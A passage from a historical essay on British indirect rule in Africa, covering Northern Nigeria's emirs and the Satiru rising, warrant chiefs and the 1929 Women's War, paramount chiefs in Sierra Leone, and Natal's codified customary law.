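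On March 10 a force of 517 soldiers and 30 British officers and sergeants attacked, together with cavalry from Sokoto. Soldiers with machine guns and rifles, followed by the cavalry, killed about 2,000 people. The Sokoto troops took some 3,000 women and children back to the city and into servitude, three years after a conquest that was supposed to end slave raiding. An Islamic court tried Dan Makafo, and the public executioner beheaded him and several other leaders. The sultan cursed anyone who built or farmed on the site. HumAngle's *Still, There Is Nothing Where Satiru Was* reports that the site was still empty in 2026.

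The emirs who stayed loyal were not necessarily content with British rule. The sultan was protecting himself. An official dispatch in The Gazette described the outbreak as aimed as much at him as at the British, and Hogendorn and Lovejoy agree that the rebels wanted to get rid of the whole ruling class. But the emir of Gwandu, whom the British had installed after the conquest, let Dan Makafo cross his territory and secretly encouraged the rebels. He lost his throne a month after the destruction of Satiru.

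### Hausa agents among non-Muslim peoples

A system built around emirs did not fit the many peoples of the Middle Belt, south of the main emirates, who were mostly not Muslim and had no emirs of their own. Some had paid tribute to an emir, while others had fought off the caliphate's slave raiders. Lugard estimated in 1906 that two million people in the protectorate were still outside British control and paid no tax. They included the Tiv, whom the British called Munshi.

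Ochonu (2008), in *Colonialism within Colonialism*, argues that officials responded by trying to make the Middle Belt more like the caliphate. They had adopted a ranking of peoples from the caliphate's writings and from European travelers, with Hausa-speaking Muslims at the top and the Middle Belt far below. C. K. Meek, Northern Nigeria's first government anthropologist, later gave a similar ranking scholarly form. Ochonu describes the policy as practical rather than cultural, since officials wanted one cheap system for the whole north.

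His later book, *Colonialism by Proxy*, is about the people who carried it out. Vartavarian (2016) explains in a review that British officials used Hausa personnel to "civilize" districts they considered too backward for indirect rule, until those districts could produce suitable leaders of their own. People there were therefore ruled by two sets of outsiders, the British and the Hausa. The Hausa personnel came from the society that had raided these people for slaves, and they held their positions only because the British backed them.

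Ochonu compares this with Indian states where Muslim princes ruled Hindu peasants. He thinks that the Nigerian version caused more conflict because it was new, whereas the princes he has in mind had held power before the British came. The Tiv and their neighbors the Idoma contested it especially strongly, since few of them spoke Hausa and caliphate culture had hardly reached them. Donald Cameron, who became governor of Nigeria in 1931, began dismantling the policy and restoring autonomy to the Middle Belt peoples. He accused his predecessors of thinking of the emirates as if they were Indian states. (In southeastern Nigeria, where most communities also had no powerful chiefs, officials appointed local men by warrant.)

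### How much power the emirs kept

Owolade thinks the emirs' legal independence was largely a façade. Britain defined their powers, chose which parts of Islamic law to keep, and passed the Slavery Proclamation with little consultation. The emirs had also lost their armies, and the high commissioner could dismiss them at will.

Heussler (1968), in *The British in Northern Nigeria*, gives a more favorable account, based partly on long conversations with retired officers. He prefers the phrase "Anglo-African government" and holds that British discipline left local leaders room for initiative. These officers had an obvious interest in this view, but other evidence also suggests that emirs had considerable freedom. In 1905 Northern Nigeria had about 400 British officials of all kinds for some nine million people. In Sokoto the sultan and his district heads made the first assessment of the general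 tax themselves, and the resident approved it without having visited every town. The whole emirate of Kano paid through its emir, and the government at first took a quarter of the tax instead of half because it could not turn the rest into cash.

Weaker emirs had less autonomy. Lugard complained in *Northern Nigeria* that British staff in Nassarawa, against his instructions, collected the tax from each village themselves and then paid the emirs their share.

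Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the emirs' power over their subjects with their independence from Britain. They clearly lost their independence, but the effect on their power at home was more mixed. Lugard claimed that most emirs before the conquest had been controlled by palace slaves and favorites, and his reforms removed many of these rivals. He reported that the sultan's authority over his district heads had grown. The emir of Kano, by contrast, disliked giving up direct control to district heads who now also answered to the British.

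Ordinary people gained a right of appeal, but only to a British officer, and they had no vote on who ruled them. Lugard wrote that "little or no extortion now exists", but he was relying on reports from the residents whose job was to stop it, and they had yet to assess much of the country. Thirty years later, Perham (1937), a British scholar generally sympathetic to the system, warned in *Native Administration in Nigeria* that the country could not move toward democracy "while autocracy reigns in the parts".

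## Appointed chiefs and the Women's War of 1929 in southeastern Nigeria

Most of the Igbo, the largest ethnic group east of the Niger, and their neighbors the Ibibio lived in communities that no one person ruled. The British had no emirs to reappoint there, so they created chiefs by issuing certificates. In late 1929, tens of thousands of women rose up against these chiefs and the courts where the chiefs sat. Police and soldiers shot and killed more than fifty of the women.

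### Villages without rulers

The largest political unit among the Igbo was the village group. There were four or five thousand of these, each with a few hundred to several thousand people. Van Allen (1975), in *Aba Riots or the Igbo Women's War?*, describes how they governed themselves. A village assembly settled disputes and discussed common business, such as how to draw more trade to the market. Anyone with something worth hearing could speak, though women spoke less often than men, and some accounts say that only men attended. After a long discussion, a few elders withdrew to consult and came back with a proposal, which took effect only if the assembly accepted it. Age grades, groups of people close in age, did much of the practical work. The young men's grades cleared paths, built bridges and collected fines. Title societies gave standing to people who could afford their fees, nearly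 all of them men.

These bodies also checked each other. Njoku (2005), in *Colonial Political Re-Engineering and the Genesis of Modern Corruption*, cites an earlier finding that a decision by one organization in a community usually failed if another rejected it. A few towns, such as Onitsha, had kings, but they were weak. In the *Annual Report of the Southern Provinces of Nigeria for the year 1934*, Hunt, the acting lieutenant governor there, wrote that among the Ibibio, too, "the idea of chieftainship has made little headway".

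Women had their own associations. A bride usually moved to her husband's village, where she joined the mikiri, the meeting of all the wives. The mikiri made rules about markets, crops and livestock that applied to men as well. She also still belonged with the women born in her home village, whose kinsmen could not have a proper funeral without them. News spread from village to village through these ties. Men controlled the land and the most profitable crops, so Van Allen does not claim that women were their equals.

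Wives whose complaints went unheard could go on strike, refusing to cook or to look after small children. Women could also "sit on" a man, which they called making war on him, usually because he had badly mistreated his wife, broken the market rules or kept letting his cows eat the women's crops. They gathered at his compound at an agreed time, danced, sang about their grievances and his failings, and banged on his hut with the pestles they used for pounding yams. In extreme cases they pulled off the roof. They stayed all night and the next day if necessary, until he promised to behave better.

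### What a warrant was worth

Afigbo's *The Warrant Chiefs* (1972) is a history of the warrant chief system from 1891 to 1929. A warrant was a certificate that made its holder a member of a native court. The government divided the region into court areas, each combining many unrelated villages, and picked one man to represent each village. He also had to carry out the district officer's orders in his village. By local standards, no one man could speak for a village, let alone command it.

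Some warrant holders were lineage heads or wealthy men who already led their villages. Van Allen writes that many others were ambitious young men who had presented themselves as friends of the conquerors. Only officials could withdraw a warrant, so a chief who satisfied the district officer had little to fear from his neighbors.

Afigbo found extortion among nearly all the warrant chiefs, according to Njoku, whose summary also draws on the historian Elizabeth Isichei. Chiefs sold judgments to the highest bidder, jailed innocent people and took their property. They could force villagers to take disputes to the native court instead of settling them themselves, and each case brought fees, fines and another chance of a bribe. A woman named Ahudi later testified that a litigant had to borrow a total of about £10 to get a hearing, or else wait six months. The tax on men that began in 1928 was 7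 shillings a year in several districts, so £10 would have covered one man's tax for 28 years.

Chiefs could profit from the government's demands for labor in much the same way. The government maintained its roads with forced labor until 1928, and a chief who decided which men went could charge for leaving a name off the list. Chiefs could also invent orders from officials. Okugo, the warrant chief of Oloko, collected £20 from villagers by telling them that the district officer wanted money for a house. He collected another £20 by saying that the officer wanted a young wife and that the village had to pay the bride's dowry. Korieh's *The Land Has Changed* takes both stories from the testimony of Nwanyeruwa, a woman of Oloko, and adds that most villagers knew the levies were Okugo's own idea but feared reprisals if they spoke up.

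European officers stopped presiding over the courts, after 1914 in Njoku's account and in 1918 in Van Allen's. The change was meant to make the courts more African, but it made matters worse by leaving much of the power with the court clerk, who was often the only person in the room who could read. He kept the records and interpreted for the district officer, and could falsify the records or mistranslate for a bribe. Women also resented chiefs for taking wives without giving them the customary right to refuse, and for taking women's crops and animals.

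### A tax on men and a count of women

The government introduced direct taxation in the east in April 1928, at 2.5 percent of a man's estimated income. It wanted native treasuries like those of the northern emirates, and it presented the tax as a replacement for forced labor on the roads. Officials had counted the men beforehand, and in Bende Division, which included Oloko, the district officer had told them the count had nothing to do with a tax.

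The first tax collections went fairly smoothly, though some men pawned themselves or their children to pay. But palm oil and palm kernels were the main source of cash, and their prices were falling. Around the town of Umuahia, a tin of oil sold for 6 shillings 11 pence in January 1929 and 5 shillings 5 pence in December, so a man had to sell about 1.3 tins to pay a tax of 7 shillings, up from about one. The price of kernels, which were the women's share of the crop, fell by about a quarter. New customs duties had also made imported goods more expensive.

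In October 1929 an assistant district officer named Cook, in temporary charge of Bende, decided that the tax rolls were inadequate because they left out wives, children and livestock. He wanted these figures for the annual statistics and as a guide to each community's wealth, though he did not need them to tax the men. His enumerators counted about five towns without trouble.

The women of Oloko, however, remembered what had followed the last count. They met in the market and agreed to do nothing as long as the enumerators questioned only men, but any woman who was approached was to raise the alarm. On November 23 Nwanyeruwa was pressing oil when Okugo's agent, a schoolteacher named Mark Emeruwa, told her to count her goats and sheep. She asked him, "Was your mother counted?" and they seized each other by the throat.

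The women sent palm leaves around the neighborhood to call for help. According to Margery Perham's account, reprinted in the American Historical Association's *Riot or Rebellion?*, they danced around Emeruwa's house all night and then moved on to Okugo's, where his people fought them with sticks and arrows. They damaged his house and demanded his cap, the symbol of his office. More than ten thousand women, by the district officer's estimate, then camped around his headquarters at Bende. The officer threw them the cap, and a court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison. The women also got a written promise that the government would not tax them.

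### From the courts to the shootings

News of the victory at Oloko spread through the markets, and women elsewhere set out to remove their own chiefs. Donations sent to Nwanyeruwa paid for delegates to travel between meetings. Women looted European trading stores in the town of Aba and other centers, broke open some prisons and attacked native courts in sixteen places, wrecking or burning most of them. In one division with about 150 court members, an official wrote that those who had escaped some indignity "could be counted on both hands".

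In the second week of December the movement reached the Ibibio in Calabar province, where the resident had ordered a similar count. One junior officer found villages empty and counted the houses and the pegs for tethering goats instead. Another lost his tax register when a crowd assaulted him. The Ibibio women therefore had evidence from their own province as well as the rumor from Oloko.

At Utu Etim Ekpo women burned the native court and looted a European store. On December 15 a platoon of 26 men opened fire on them with rifles and a Lewis light machine gun. At Opobo, a day or two later, the district officer had agreed to meet seven leaders, but by Perham's account about 1,500 women came, many carrying heavy sticks. The leaders asked him to write down his promises. When he handed out copies, they wanted them in envelopes with two-shilling stamps. The women taunted the soldiers, saying they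 knew the men would not shoot, and then struck at the district officer across a bamboo fence. As the fence gave way, the lieutenant shot the leader in the head, and his men fired two volleys into the crowd.

Sources give different death tolls. According to Hansard (1930), the official record of parliamentary debates, a minister told Parliament in January 1930 that 48 people had died: six at Abak, four at Utu Etim Ekpo and 38 at Opobo. Later accounts raise the figure for Utu Etim Ekpo to 18, and Perham gives 32 for Opobo. Together with the minister's figure for Abak, these make 56. Korieh puts the total at 53 women. Van Allen writes that the women seriously injured nobody, but an official list of penalties mentions a murder in one town without naming the victim.

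The government then made whole communities pay for the damage. In Owerri division, officials set a base charge of a quarter of the annual tax, added to it for towns that had joined in, and took off 5 pence for towns that had not. Several places that had done nothing still paid 1 shilling 4 pence per man, while one town that had taken part paid 7 shillings. Officials charged the men, whom they expected to control their wives better in future.

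### The inquiry and the causes of the revolt

After a hurried first inquiry, the governor appointed a commission of two African and three European members under the chief justice. It heard 485 witnesses, about a hundred of them women, over 38 days, according to Davies's *The Aba Womens Rebellion*. The commission called persecution and corruption by native court members a main contributing cause of the revolt. It also examined 13 cases in which police or troops had fired and found the firing unjustified in eight, including the one at Utu Etim Ekpo, as a member of Parliament noted in Hansard (1930). The government accepted several proposals for reform but saw no grounds to discipline the officers who had commanded the troops, a minister said in Hansard (1931).

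Korieh thinks historians have paid too little attention to the economy, and reads the revolt mainly as a peasant protest. Women meeting at Umuahia on December 4 demanded 10 shillings for a tin of oil and 9 for a bushel of kernels, about twice what traders were paying. Many also wanted the government to stop taxing men. Falling prices and the counting of women explain the timing. Warrant chiefs had been extorting money across the southeast for years, but the revolt broke out when officials started counting women, and it stayed largely within two provinces that depended on palm oil. Fear of a tax on women cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the movement grew after the women of Oloko received their written promise. Some of them, with good reason, did not believe it, but that hardly explains why women elsewhere burned courthouses.

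Afigbo and others instead blame a form of government that was foreign to the region. The women's choice of targets supports this view. The district officer in Ahoada reported that women attacked only the houses of people connected with the court. But the resident of Owerri province noted that they made no distinction between court members who were customary heads and those who were not, which suggests that they cared less about whether a chief had a traditional claim to office than about the power his warrant gave him over them. One group of women petitioned to "select new men" in place of the chiefs who had oppressed them, so they could accept having chiefs as long as they had a say in choosing them.

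Neither explanation accounts for why women, rather than men, rose. Most district officers assumed that men were secretly in charge, and one senior official blamed the dry season for making women "neurotic". Van Allen argues that women were defending a political role that the British had never noticed. They organized through their own meetings and used an old sanction of their own on a far larger scale than before. They also asked for seats on the native courts and for a woman as district officer. Korieh objects that they did not act for women alone, since they spoke up for men who paid tax. But the wives' meetings had always made rules for everyone, which weakens this objection. He is more persuasive in arguing that men stayed away because many remembered British massacres in earlier campaigns and people widely believed that soldiers would not fire on women.

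### Were the new councils more accountable?

In February and March 1930 the government suspended at least eleven chiefs and jailed three of them for six months. A wider reorganization took several more years. Officials had already begun to study local institutions after tax disturbances in neighboring Warri Province in 1927, so the revolt hastened the reform more than it started it. After the revolt, officials wrote a report on each clan and replaced the large court areas with small clan and village courts. Many of these had "massed benches", where many judges sat together. The villages usually decided how many judges to send and whom.

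Hunt conceded in his 1934 report that the old courts had been unrepresentative and corrupt, and wrote that corruption had since fallen but not disappeared. He was judging his own government's work, but Van Allen, a critic of that government, also credits the reforms with ending the warrant chiefs' corruption and making women and their property safer. The warrant chiefs had answered only to officials, while the new judges answered partly to the villages that sent them. Bribing a whole bench would also have been expensive.

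Officials still kept much control. The district officer could review any case, and litigants outside the more advanced areas seldom used their new right of appeal. The eastern native administrations received half of the direct tax, but the district officer usually held the money. Protests over tax and prices continued through the 1930s.

Women gained less than men. The government appointed women to a few native courts, including those at Nguru and Okpala, but this was poor compensation for losing "sitting on a man", a punishment that the wives of any village could use against any man. The government had long banned people from punishing wrongdoers themselves, and the reformed administration was strong enough to enforce the ban, which ended the practice.

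The revolt may still have had a lasting effect on women's politics. *When Women March* (Economic Research Southern Africa, 2020) combines colonial prison records with surveys from 2003 to 2014. In areas where more women were jailed during the revolt, women of the next generation were more likely to vote and take part in community politics. But these areas may already have had stronger women's associations, so the revolt may not be the cause.

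## Paramount chiefs and ruling families in Sierra Leone

The interior of Sierra Leone already had chiefs before British rule, unlike the communities in southeastern Nigeria where the British gave chiefs' powers to men for the first time. Many of these chiefs ruled a small group of villages with advice from the headmen. Britain kept them but limited each chieftaincy to families it recognized. The paramount chiefs, who are the highest-ranking chiefs, still come from those families. Some chiefdoms have one such family and others have several, so researchers can test whether competition for the office restrains the chiefs who hold it.

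### From treaty partner to subordinate

The colony began in 1788 as a settlement for freed slaves around Freetown, and for most of the next century the British dealt with the interior by treaty. *Chiefs* (Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson, 2013) describes an 1890 treaty with Joseh, chief of Koya in the east. Joseh promised British subjects free passage and the right to own property and build, and he agreed to let the governor settle their disputes with his people. In return he would get £10 a year as long as he kept the roads clean.

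In 1896 Governor Frederic Cardew declared a protectorate over the interior without the chiefs' agreement, and rulers who had signed treaties as independent chiefs became his subordinates. To pay for the new administration, he introduced a hut tax in January 1898 of 10 shillings a year for larger houses and 5 shillings for those with three rooms or fewer. Twenty-four chiefs petitioned against the tax, which many of them saw as an attack on their sovereignty as well as a burden on their people. Cardew kept the tax and jailed chiefs who refused to pay.

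War broke out in February, after officials acting on rumors tried to arrest Bai Bureh, a chief of the Temne people in the north. His fighters held off the British for months. He made two peace offers, but Cardew would accept only unconditional surrender and ordered his troops to burn villages and farmland in rebel territory. Bai Bureh surrendered in November. In a separate rising in the south, Mende fighters killed 300 to 500 people, including officials and traders from Freetown. The government later hanged 96 rebels, most of them Mende.

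The old ruling lines survived defeat. British troops burned down Joseh's town and the government imprisoned him for a year, but he returned to office in 1899, and his younger brother succeeded him in 1907. Bai Bureh came back from exile in 1905 and became chief again. The government had established its authority but still needed chiefs to collect the tax.

### An office for life

Under the new system, a body called the Tribal Authority elected each paramount chief for life. Around 1900 it usually consisted of 5 to 15 headmen and lesser chiefs, and by the 1950s it had some 40 to 60 members. Only members of ruling families could be candidates, and ordinary taxpayers chose neither the chief nor his electors.

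The law also made the paramount chief his chiefdom's tax collector and its highest authority in civil disputes. Previously, a Mende subject in a dispute with his own ruler could appeal to a neighboring one without causing offense. Such an appeal now carried much less weight because the neighbor had no legal power outside his own chiefdom.

A chief who pleased the British could be very hard to remove. After the 1898 war, officials split up the territory of Nyagua, a powerful Mende ruler whom they had exiled, and made a woman named Matolo chief of one part, Nongowa. Her daughter Humonya succeeded her in 1908 and moved the capital close to the British officer at Kenema. She extorted money and labor from her people and punished opponents harshly, with the governor's support, and held office until 1918.

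Chiefs also had power over villagers through their control of land and labor. A 1927 ordinance made the paramount chief "custodian of the land" and barred people born outside the chiefdom, known as strangers, from buying any. Chiefs could call people out for "communal labor" and often used it to bring in their own harvests. In 1923 about 15 percent of the protectorate's people were still in servitude, many of them to chiefs. The government outlawed slavery there only in 1928.

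Much of the tax went to the chiefs and their staff. Hailey found that in 1948 the protectorate's native administrations spent 58 percent of their revenue on administration, mostly to pay chiefs, other officeholders and court members. They spent less than 5 percent on education, and 72 of the 128 administrations with data budgeted nothing for it.

Independence in 1961 changed little. In 1966 councilors in Bonthe district complained that their paramount chief had taken land unfairly, made people work without pay on roads that served his farms, and fined and locked up those who resisted. The district officer "severely warned" the petitioners, who then had to sign a letter begging for forgiveness. Kpaka (2021), in *Essays on traditional institutions and their impact on economic and political outcomes*, attributes the chiefs' place in the state to a bargain between educated elites and traditional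 rulers. Such a bargain would help explain why the new government was so reluctant to side with the villagers.

### Counting the ruling families

The government keeps no official list of ruling families, so in 2011 researchers working for Acemoglu and colleagues visited all 149 chiefdoms to make one. They interviewed members of every ruling family and the elders, known locally as "encyclopedias", who preserve each chiefdom's oral history. The average chiefdom had four families, and the number ranged from one to twelve. The final version of the study appeared in 2014.

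A paramount chief is elected for life and never faces reelection, but the electors can choose his successor from a different ruling family. In 2009 the electors of Lower Banta replaced the Margai family with the Nyamas because they thought the previous chief had favored his relatives in legal disputes. The same year, electors in Sogbini rejected the Bio family, which had ruled since the first treaty with the British, after a Bio chief had spent more time drinking than governing. In a chiefdom with only one ruling family, the electors would have had to choose another of the chief's relatives. Where there are more families, a candidate also has to satisfy more groups to win. The number of families is an imperfect measure of competition, since branches of one family can be bitter rivals.

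To check whether having more ruling families spreads power, the study squares each family's share of past chiefs and adds the squares. If one family supplied three of the last four chiefs and another supplied one, the score is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The average score is 0.54, and scores fall as the number of families rises. This pattern is partly built into the measure, because a chiefdom with one family always scores 1.

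Case histories suggest that chance played a large part in how many ruling families a chiefdom had, which lessens the more serious worry that richer or better-connected places ended up with more. In Bagbo the founding chief, Boima Jah, died in 1884 without sons. His aide took over as regent, a temporary chief, and was followed by the son of one of Jah's daughters. Both men's families gained the right to compete for the chieftaincy. Simbaru always had a male heir, so it still has only one ruling family. The number of families in each chiefdom had settled by about 1920.

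Tax records from 1898 to 1902 support the same conclusion. Among the 87 chiefdoms that the researchers could match to an assessment, those with more ruling families were no richer, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Chiefdoms with more ruling families were slightly closer to the railroad and the main towns, but adjusting for this and other geographic differences lowers the estimated effects on schooling by only about one percentage point.

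The study relates each outcome to the logarithm of the number of families, because the step from one family to two appears to matter more than the step from seven to eight. Chiefdoms in the bottom quarter average 1.8 families and those in the top quarter 7.7. For literacy:

estimated difference = 0.046 × ln(7.7 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 0.067, or about 7 percentage points

The same calculation gives the other differences in the table.

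| Outcome | Difference between 7.7 and 1.8 families (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Can read and write | +7 |
| Works outside farming | +2.3 |
| Child under five has moderate or severe anemia | −13 |
| Rice farmer had to ask a chief for permission to use a plot | −8 |
| Attends community meetings | −12 |
| Belongs to a labor gang (a group that sells its work collectively) | −10 |
| Belongs to a secret society | −7 |
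| Helped clear brush from the road in the past month | −12 |

These are large differences in a country where about a third of people could read and only 11 percent worked outside farming. But the raw literacy rates in the bottom and top quarters were 31 and 33 percent, so most of the 7-point gap appears only after sensible adjustments, mainly comparing chiefdoms within the same district and accounting for those the British had merged.

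Land is a plausible channel. Strangers in particular were more likely to be able to sell the plots they farmed where there were more ruling families, and people who can keep or sell their land have more reason to invest in it. The results hold after adjusting for whether a respondent belongs to a ruling family or lives with a village headman, so the study finds little support for the alternative explanation that more ruling families means more people with a relative in power.

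The princes of India also held office for life, and Iyer thought their long reigns helped explain why their territories did better than British ones. In Sierra Leone, life tenure seems to have had worse results where only one family could hold the office.

### Respect for chiefs and what it means

The results in the lower half of the table are surprising if chiefs with fewer rivals govern worse. People under these chiefs go to more meetings, join more groups and do more unpaid community work, which social scientists usually associate with good government. Respondents also sounded more deferential where there were fewer ruling families, with more of them agreeing that "we should have more respect for authority" and that only older people are mature enough to lead.

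Acemoglu and colleagues argue that powerful chiefs have captured local groups and meetings. A chief can use a meeting to watch people and tell them what to do, and anthropologists working in Sierra Leone have described meetings that present a consensus on matters the elite has already settled in private. A villager who needs the chief's permission to farm, or his favor in court, has good reason to attend. A villager who has spent years cultivating the chief also stands to lose if the chief's power shrinks. When the researchers asked a paramount chief in Kono district whether he could sway his people's votes for the national government, he said they went left or right as he told them.

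Respect for chiefs in Sierra Leone is lower where schooling and children's health are better, which counts against the view that chiefs earn respect by serving people well. But many rural Sierra Leoneans do prefer chiefs to the elected local councils created in 2004, because they think chiefs settle disputes better and do more to defend customary land rights. Chiefs are also popular in much of the rest of Africa.

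Schools and clinics are only part of what a chief provides, which weakens that objection. A study of Kenema district in the 1970s found little open conflict in Simbaru, which had a single ruling family, and intense feuding in several chiefdoms that had more than one. People may value a quiet chiefdom, and neighbors who are not feuding may find it easier to clear a road together. The survey question is also a poor measure of respect for chiefs. It does not mention them, and someone who thinks there should be more respect for authority may believe there is too little now.

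A newer experiment suggests that both readings are partly right. Grieco showed property owners in 118 villages videos about a local tax. More of them paid, and they felt more obliged to, when the video included their paramount chief explaining that the chiefdom was working with the district council on the tax. In other versions, chiefs stressed either their power to coerce or their accountability to the people. Grieco concludes from the results and 300 interviews that chiefs' authority depends on both.

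A survey showing that people respect their chief does not establish that they consent to his rule. The survey would be better evidence of consent if people could refuse the chief without risking their land or a court case, but the villagers with the least protection against him are least able to do so.

### Chiefs and the civil war

Sierra Leone's civil war began in 1991, when the Revolutionary United Front launched a rebellion against the ruling All People's Congress. The anthropologist Paul Richards and others have argued that abuse by chiefs was a major cause, and that the war was partly a revolt of "youths" against elders. The word "youth" has as much to do with power as age, since people in Sierra Leone often use it for anyone under 50.

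The first paramount chief the rebels killed was J. B. Bunduka of Mandu, but his killing is ambiguous evidence for the argument that chiefly abuse fueled the rebellion. Mandu had only one ruling family, and Bunduka did not belong to it. President Siaka Stevens had installed him in 1983 to gain political control of the area, so the rebels may have been attacking Stevens's party as much as the chieftaincy. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the argument but do not test whether places with fewer ruling families produced more rebels.

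Armed groups had ruled much of the countryside by force during the war, and afterward the government made reinstating hereditary chiefs a priority. Britain paid for a program that built houses for the chiefs. Villagers who welcomed them back were comparing them with the armed groups, which is a low standard.

### The law in 2026

*The Chieftaincy Act, 2009*, which the Parliament of Sierra Leone passed after the war, still requires a candidate for paramount chief to descend from a ruling house that existed at independence on April 27, 1961. The electorate is larger than before and consists of chiefs, other officeholders and one councilor for every 20 taxpayers, but taxpayers do not vote directly. When there are more than two candidates, one needs 55 percent of the vote to win on the first ballot. A sole candidate still needs a majority. Ministers and political parties may not back any candidate,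 a rule that would have prohibited Stevens's interference in Mandu.

Once elected, a paramount chief answers mainly to the national government. Only the president can remove him, for gross misconduct, after a public inquiry led by a senior judge has found against him. The councilors who elected him cannot vote him out. Villagers have more say over their town chief. Taxpayers elect town chiefs and can ask the chiefdom's committee to remove them, though many serve for decades.

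In October 2023 the local government minister, Tamba Lamina, said the government would review the Chieftaincy Act (Fofanah, *Sierra Leone to review Chieftaincy Act*, 2023). He also said that conflicts between chiefs and their subjects had left five chiefdoms without a paramount chief, and that the government had reinstated four of the five chiefs after investigations. Officials therefore decided whether a chief could return after being forced out by such a conflict.

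The 2009 act still appears to be in force, and the government has been drawing chiefs further into the state. In 2025 President Julius Maada Bio spoke of possibly giving chiefs more authority, according to State House's *National Council of Paramount Chiefs Congratulates Sierra Leone's President Bio*. At a July 2026 briefing, summarized in Jalloh's *Government Weekly Press Conference* (2026), a chiefs' representative said that many local councils now include three or four paramount chiefs instead of one, and Lamina said that elections for paramount chief had become more peaceful.

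Land law may change the chiefs' position more than any new chieftaincy act. In November 2026 Parliament debated a bill to establish and register land titles across the country. Kannah (2026) reported in *Land Grabbing, Customary Ownership Concerns Dominate Parliamentary Debate* that members worried about land grabs and what would happen to customary ownership. Secure titles would give villagers less reason to seek a chief's favor, but a chief who influences registration could use it to reward his allies.

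## Written customary law, women and land in Natal and southern Africa

Natal, a British colony on the east coast of southern Africa, wrote customary law into a statutory code. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, chiefs judged disputes largely by unwritten custom, which could change as people's habits did. Natal practiced indirect rule half a century before Lugard took charge of Northern Nigeria, and parts of its code were still in force after apartheid ended.

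### Shepstone and the supreme chief

Britain annexed Natal in 1843 and at first declared that the Cape Colony's Roman-Dutch law applied to everyone, but it had no means of imposing this on an African population that far outnumbered the settlers. Bennett and Pillay's *The Natal and KwaZulu Codes* describes the compromise that followed. An ordinance of 1849 let chiefs judge disputes by customary law under the supervision of white magistrates, unless a custom was "repugnant to the general principles of humanity". It also made the lieutenant-governor supreme chief over the colony's Africans, in place of the Zulu king, and gave him a court that heard appeals from both chiefs and magistrates.

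Theophilus Shepstone, a missionary's son who spoke Zulu, ran this system for three decades. McClendon in *'A Dangerous Doctrine'* calls it an early version of what the British later named indirect rule. The colony set up reserves for Africans on the land least suited to farming and appointed chiefs where none had existed. Carnelley (2023) writes that Africans in the reserves were mostly politically independent under these chiefs, but that the colony controlled the chiefs through the supreme chief and, below him, the secretary for native affairs.

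Shepstone was that secretary, and he also heard appeals from the magistrates. The official who supervised the chiefs therefore also decided what custom was. *The history of the creation of the Customary Law of Marriage* (Mamashela, 2022) reports that Shepstone justified hearing these appeals by saying that he acted as the supreme chief's induna, or deputy, in keeping with custom.

In 1873 Langalibalele, chief of the Hlubi people, failed to make his young men register their guns, and fled when troops came for him. The lieutenant-governor, who had sent the troops that caught him, used his title of supreme chief to preside over the trial. He applied a makeshift version of customary law and banished Langalibalele for life. The case caused a scandal in Britain, and the government there sent a general, Garnet Wolseley, to put Natal's administration in order.

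### From practice to code

A commission had asked for a written code as early as 1852. It found that each magistrate was applying his own idea of customary law, and that Africans were discussing the contradictions. Shepstone blocked the plan for more than twenty years, arguing that writing custom down would make it artificially rigid. He was right, but he also benefited from keeping the law unwritten because he was the leading authority on it.

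The colony's Legislative Council forced him to begin the Code of Native Law in 1875, and a board finished it in 1878. Bennett and Pillay judge that it had little to do with what people did, and was so vague that magistrates went on interpreting it as they liked. The council then spent years amending it, though very few members knew anything about customary law, and passed a revised Code in 1891. That version lasted until 1932, partly because it was so hard to amend.

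Few other colonies put custom into a statute, but officials in much of British Africa also turned practice into law. They asked chiefs and older men what the custom was and wrote down the answers as general rules, which courts then applied to everyone. The men who answered had good reason to describe a society where sons obeyed fathers and wives obeyed husbands. The written rules also tended to leave out the exceptions that families had always negotiated among themselves.

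Natal's courts applied the Code by territory, though it supposedly recorded Zulu custom. It therefore covered Sotho families who moved into Natal but not Zulu families who moved to another province.

### One twin's cattle

In 1929 two brothers in the Estcourt district of Natal, Dhlozi and Kula, went to court over 38 cattle and 18 goats. The animals had belonged to Kula's twin, Nyovana, who had worked in Johannesburg for several years and sent money home to Kula to buy livestock. Nyovana died without an heir. Under the Code, his property went to Dhlozi, the eldest brother. Kula argued that custom treated twins as one person, so the surviving twin kept everything.

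McClendon, working from the court record, found that Dhlozi was the only witness who denied this custom. The family had buried Kula's clothes and sticks with his dead twin and given Kula his brother's. Kula also planned to marry his twin's fiancée, using eleven of the cattle as bridewealth, the property a groom's family gives to the bride's. Chief Peni Mabaso heard the case first and ruled for Kula. Dhlozi appealed to the white native commissioner, and the chief came to court to explain his decision.

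Kula then lost the case by admitting that in the old days people had killed one of every pair of twins. The commissioner concluded that inheritance between twins had begun only in the last 50 or 60 years, whereas inheritance by the eldest son dated from "time immemorial". The appeal court agreed. It quoted a legal textbook's definition of custom as conduct that nobody had seen begin, and called it "a dangerous doctrine" to let a modern local practice displace an ancient law.

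The commissioner estimated that the twin custom was about as old as the Code. The rule it conflicted with, that all the property in a homestead belonged to its head, may not have been ancient either. Chief Peni conceded under cross-examination that "Shepstone laid down" this rule.

McClendon points out that historians usually, and rightly, count chiefs among those who gained from written custom, but in this case a chief defended a new practice and white judges overruled him in the name of tradition. Few court records from the period survive, so nobody can say how often this happened. The case does show that codification made Peni's judgment an error, when earlier it would have become part of the custom.

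### Women as lifelong minors

The Code made an African woman a minor for life. Her guardian was normally her father until she married, then her husband, and if she was widowed, his heir. To sue, even for divorce, which was the usual reason women went to court, she had to find a male guardian to join the case as co-plaintiff. Under male primogeniture, property went to the eldest son or, if there was no son, to another male relative. A widow or daughter inherited nothing and depended on the heir to support her.

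Bridewealth was much older than the colony. It joined two families and gave the husband's family a claim to the children. If a wife left, her husband could demand back some of the cattle he had given for her, so her father had a reason to return her to him. Shepstone's marriage rules of 1869 limited an ordinary man's payment to ten cattle. They also required an official witness to ask the bride in public whether she consented.

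The consent rule supports Mamashela's argument that colonial legislation did not only strengthen men. It also encouraged brides and grooms to choose for themselves and reduced fathers' powers over their children. But the new divorce law seems to have had drawbacks as well as benefits. Custom had let a marriage end once it had irretrievably broken down. The colony's law required one spouse to prove the other's guilt on one of five grounds in an adversarial hearing, which must have been hard for a woman who could not go to court without a male relative.

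Women had not been free before the Code. The Zulu kingdom had taken young men and women from their homesteads to serve the state, and decades of war had unsettled families across the region. The Code's picture of a timeless family order was therefore false, since the arrangements it fixed in law had been changing quickly for a century.

### Husbands, chiefs and migrant labor

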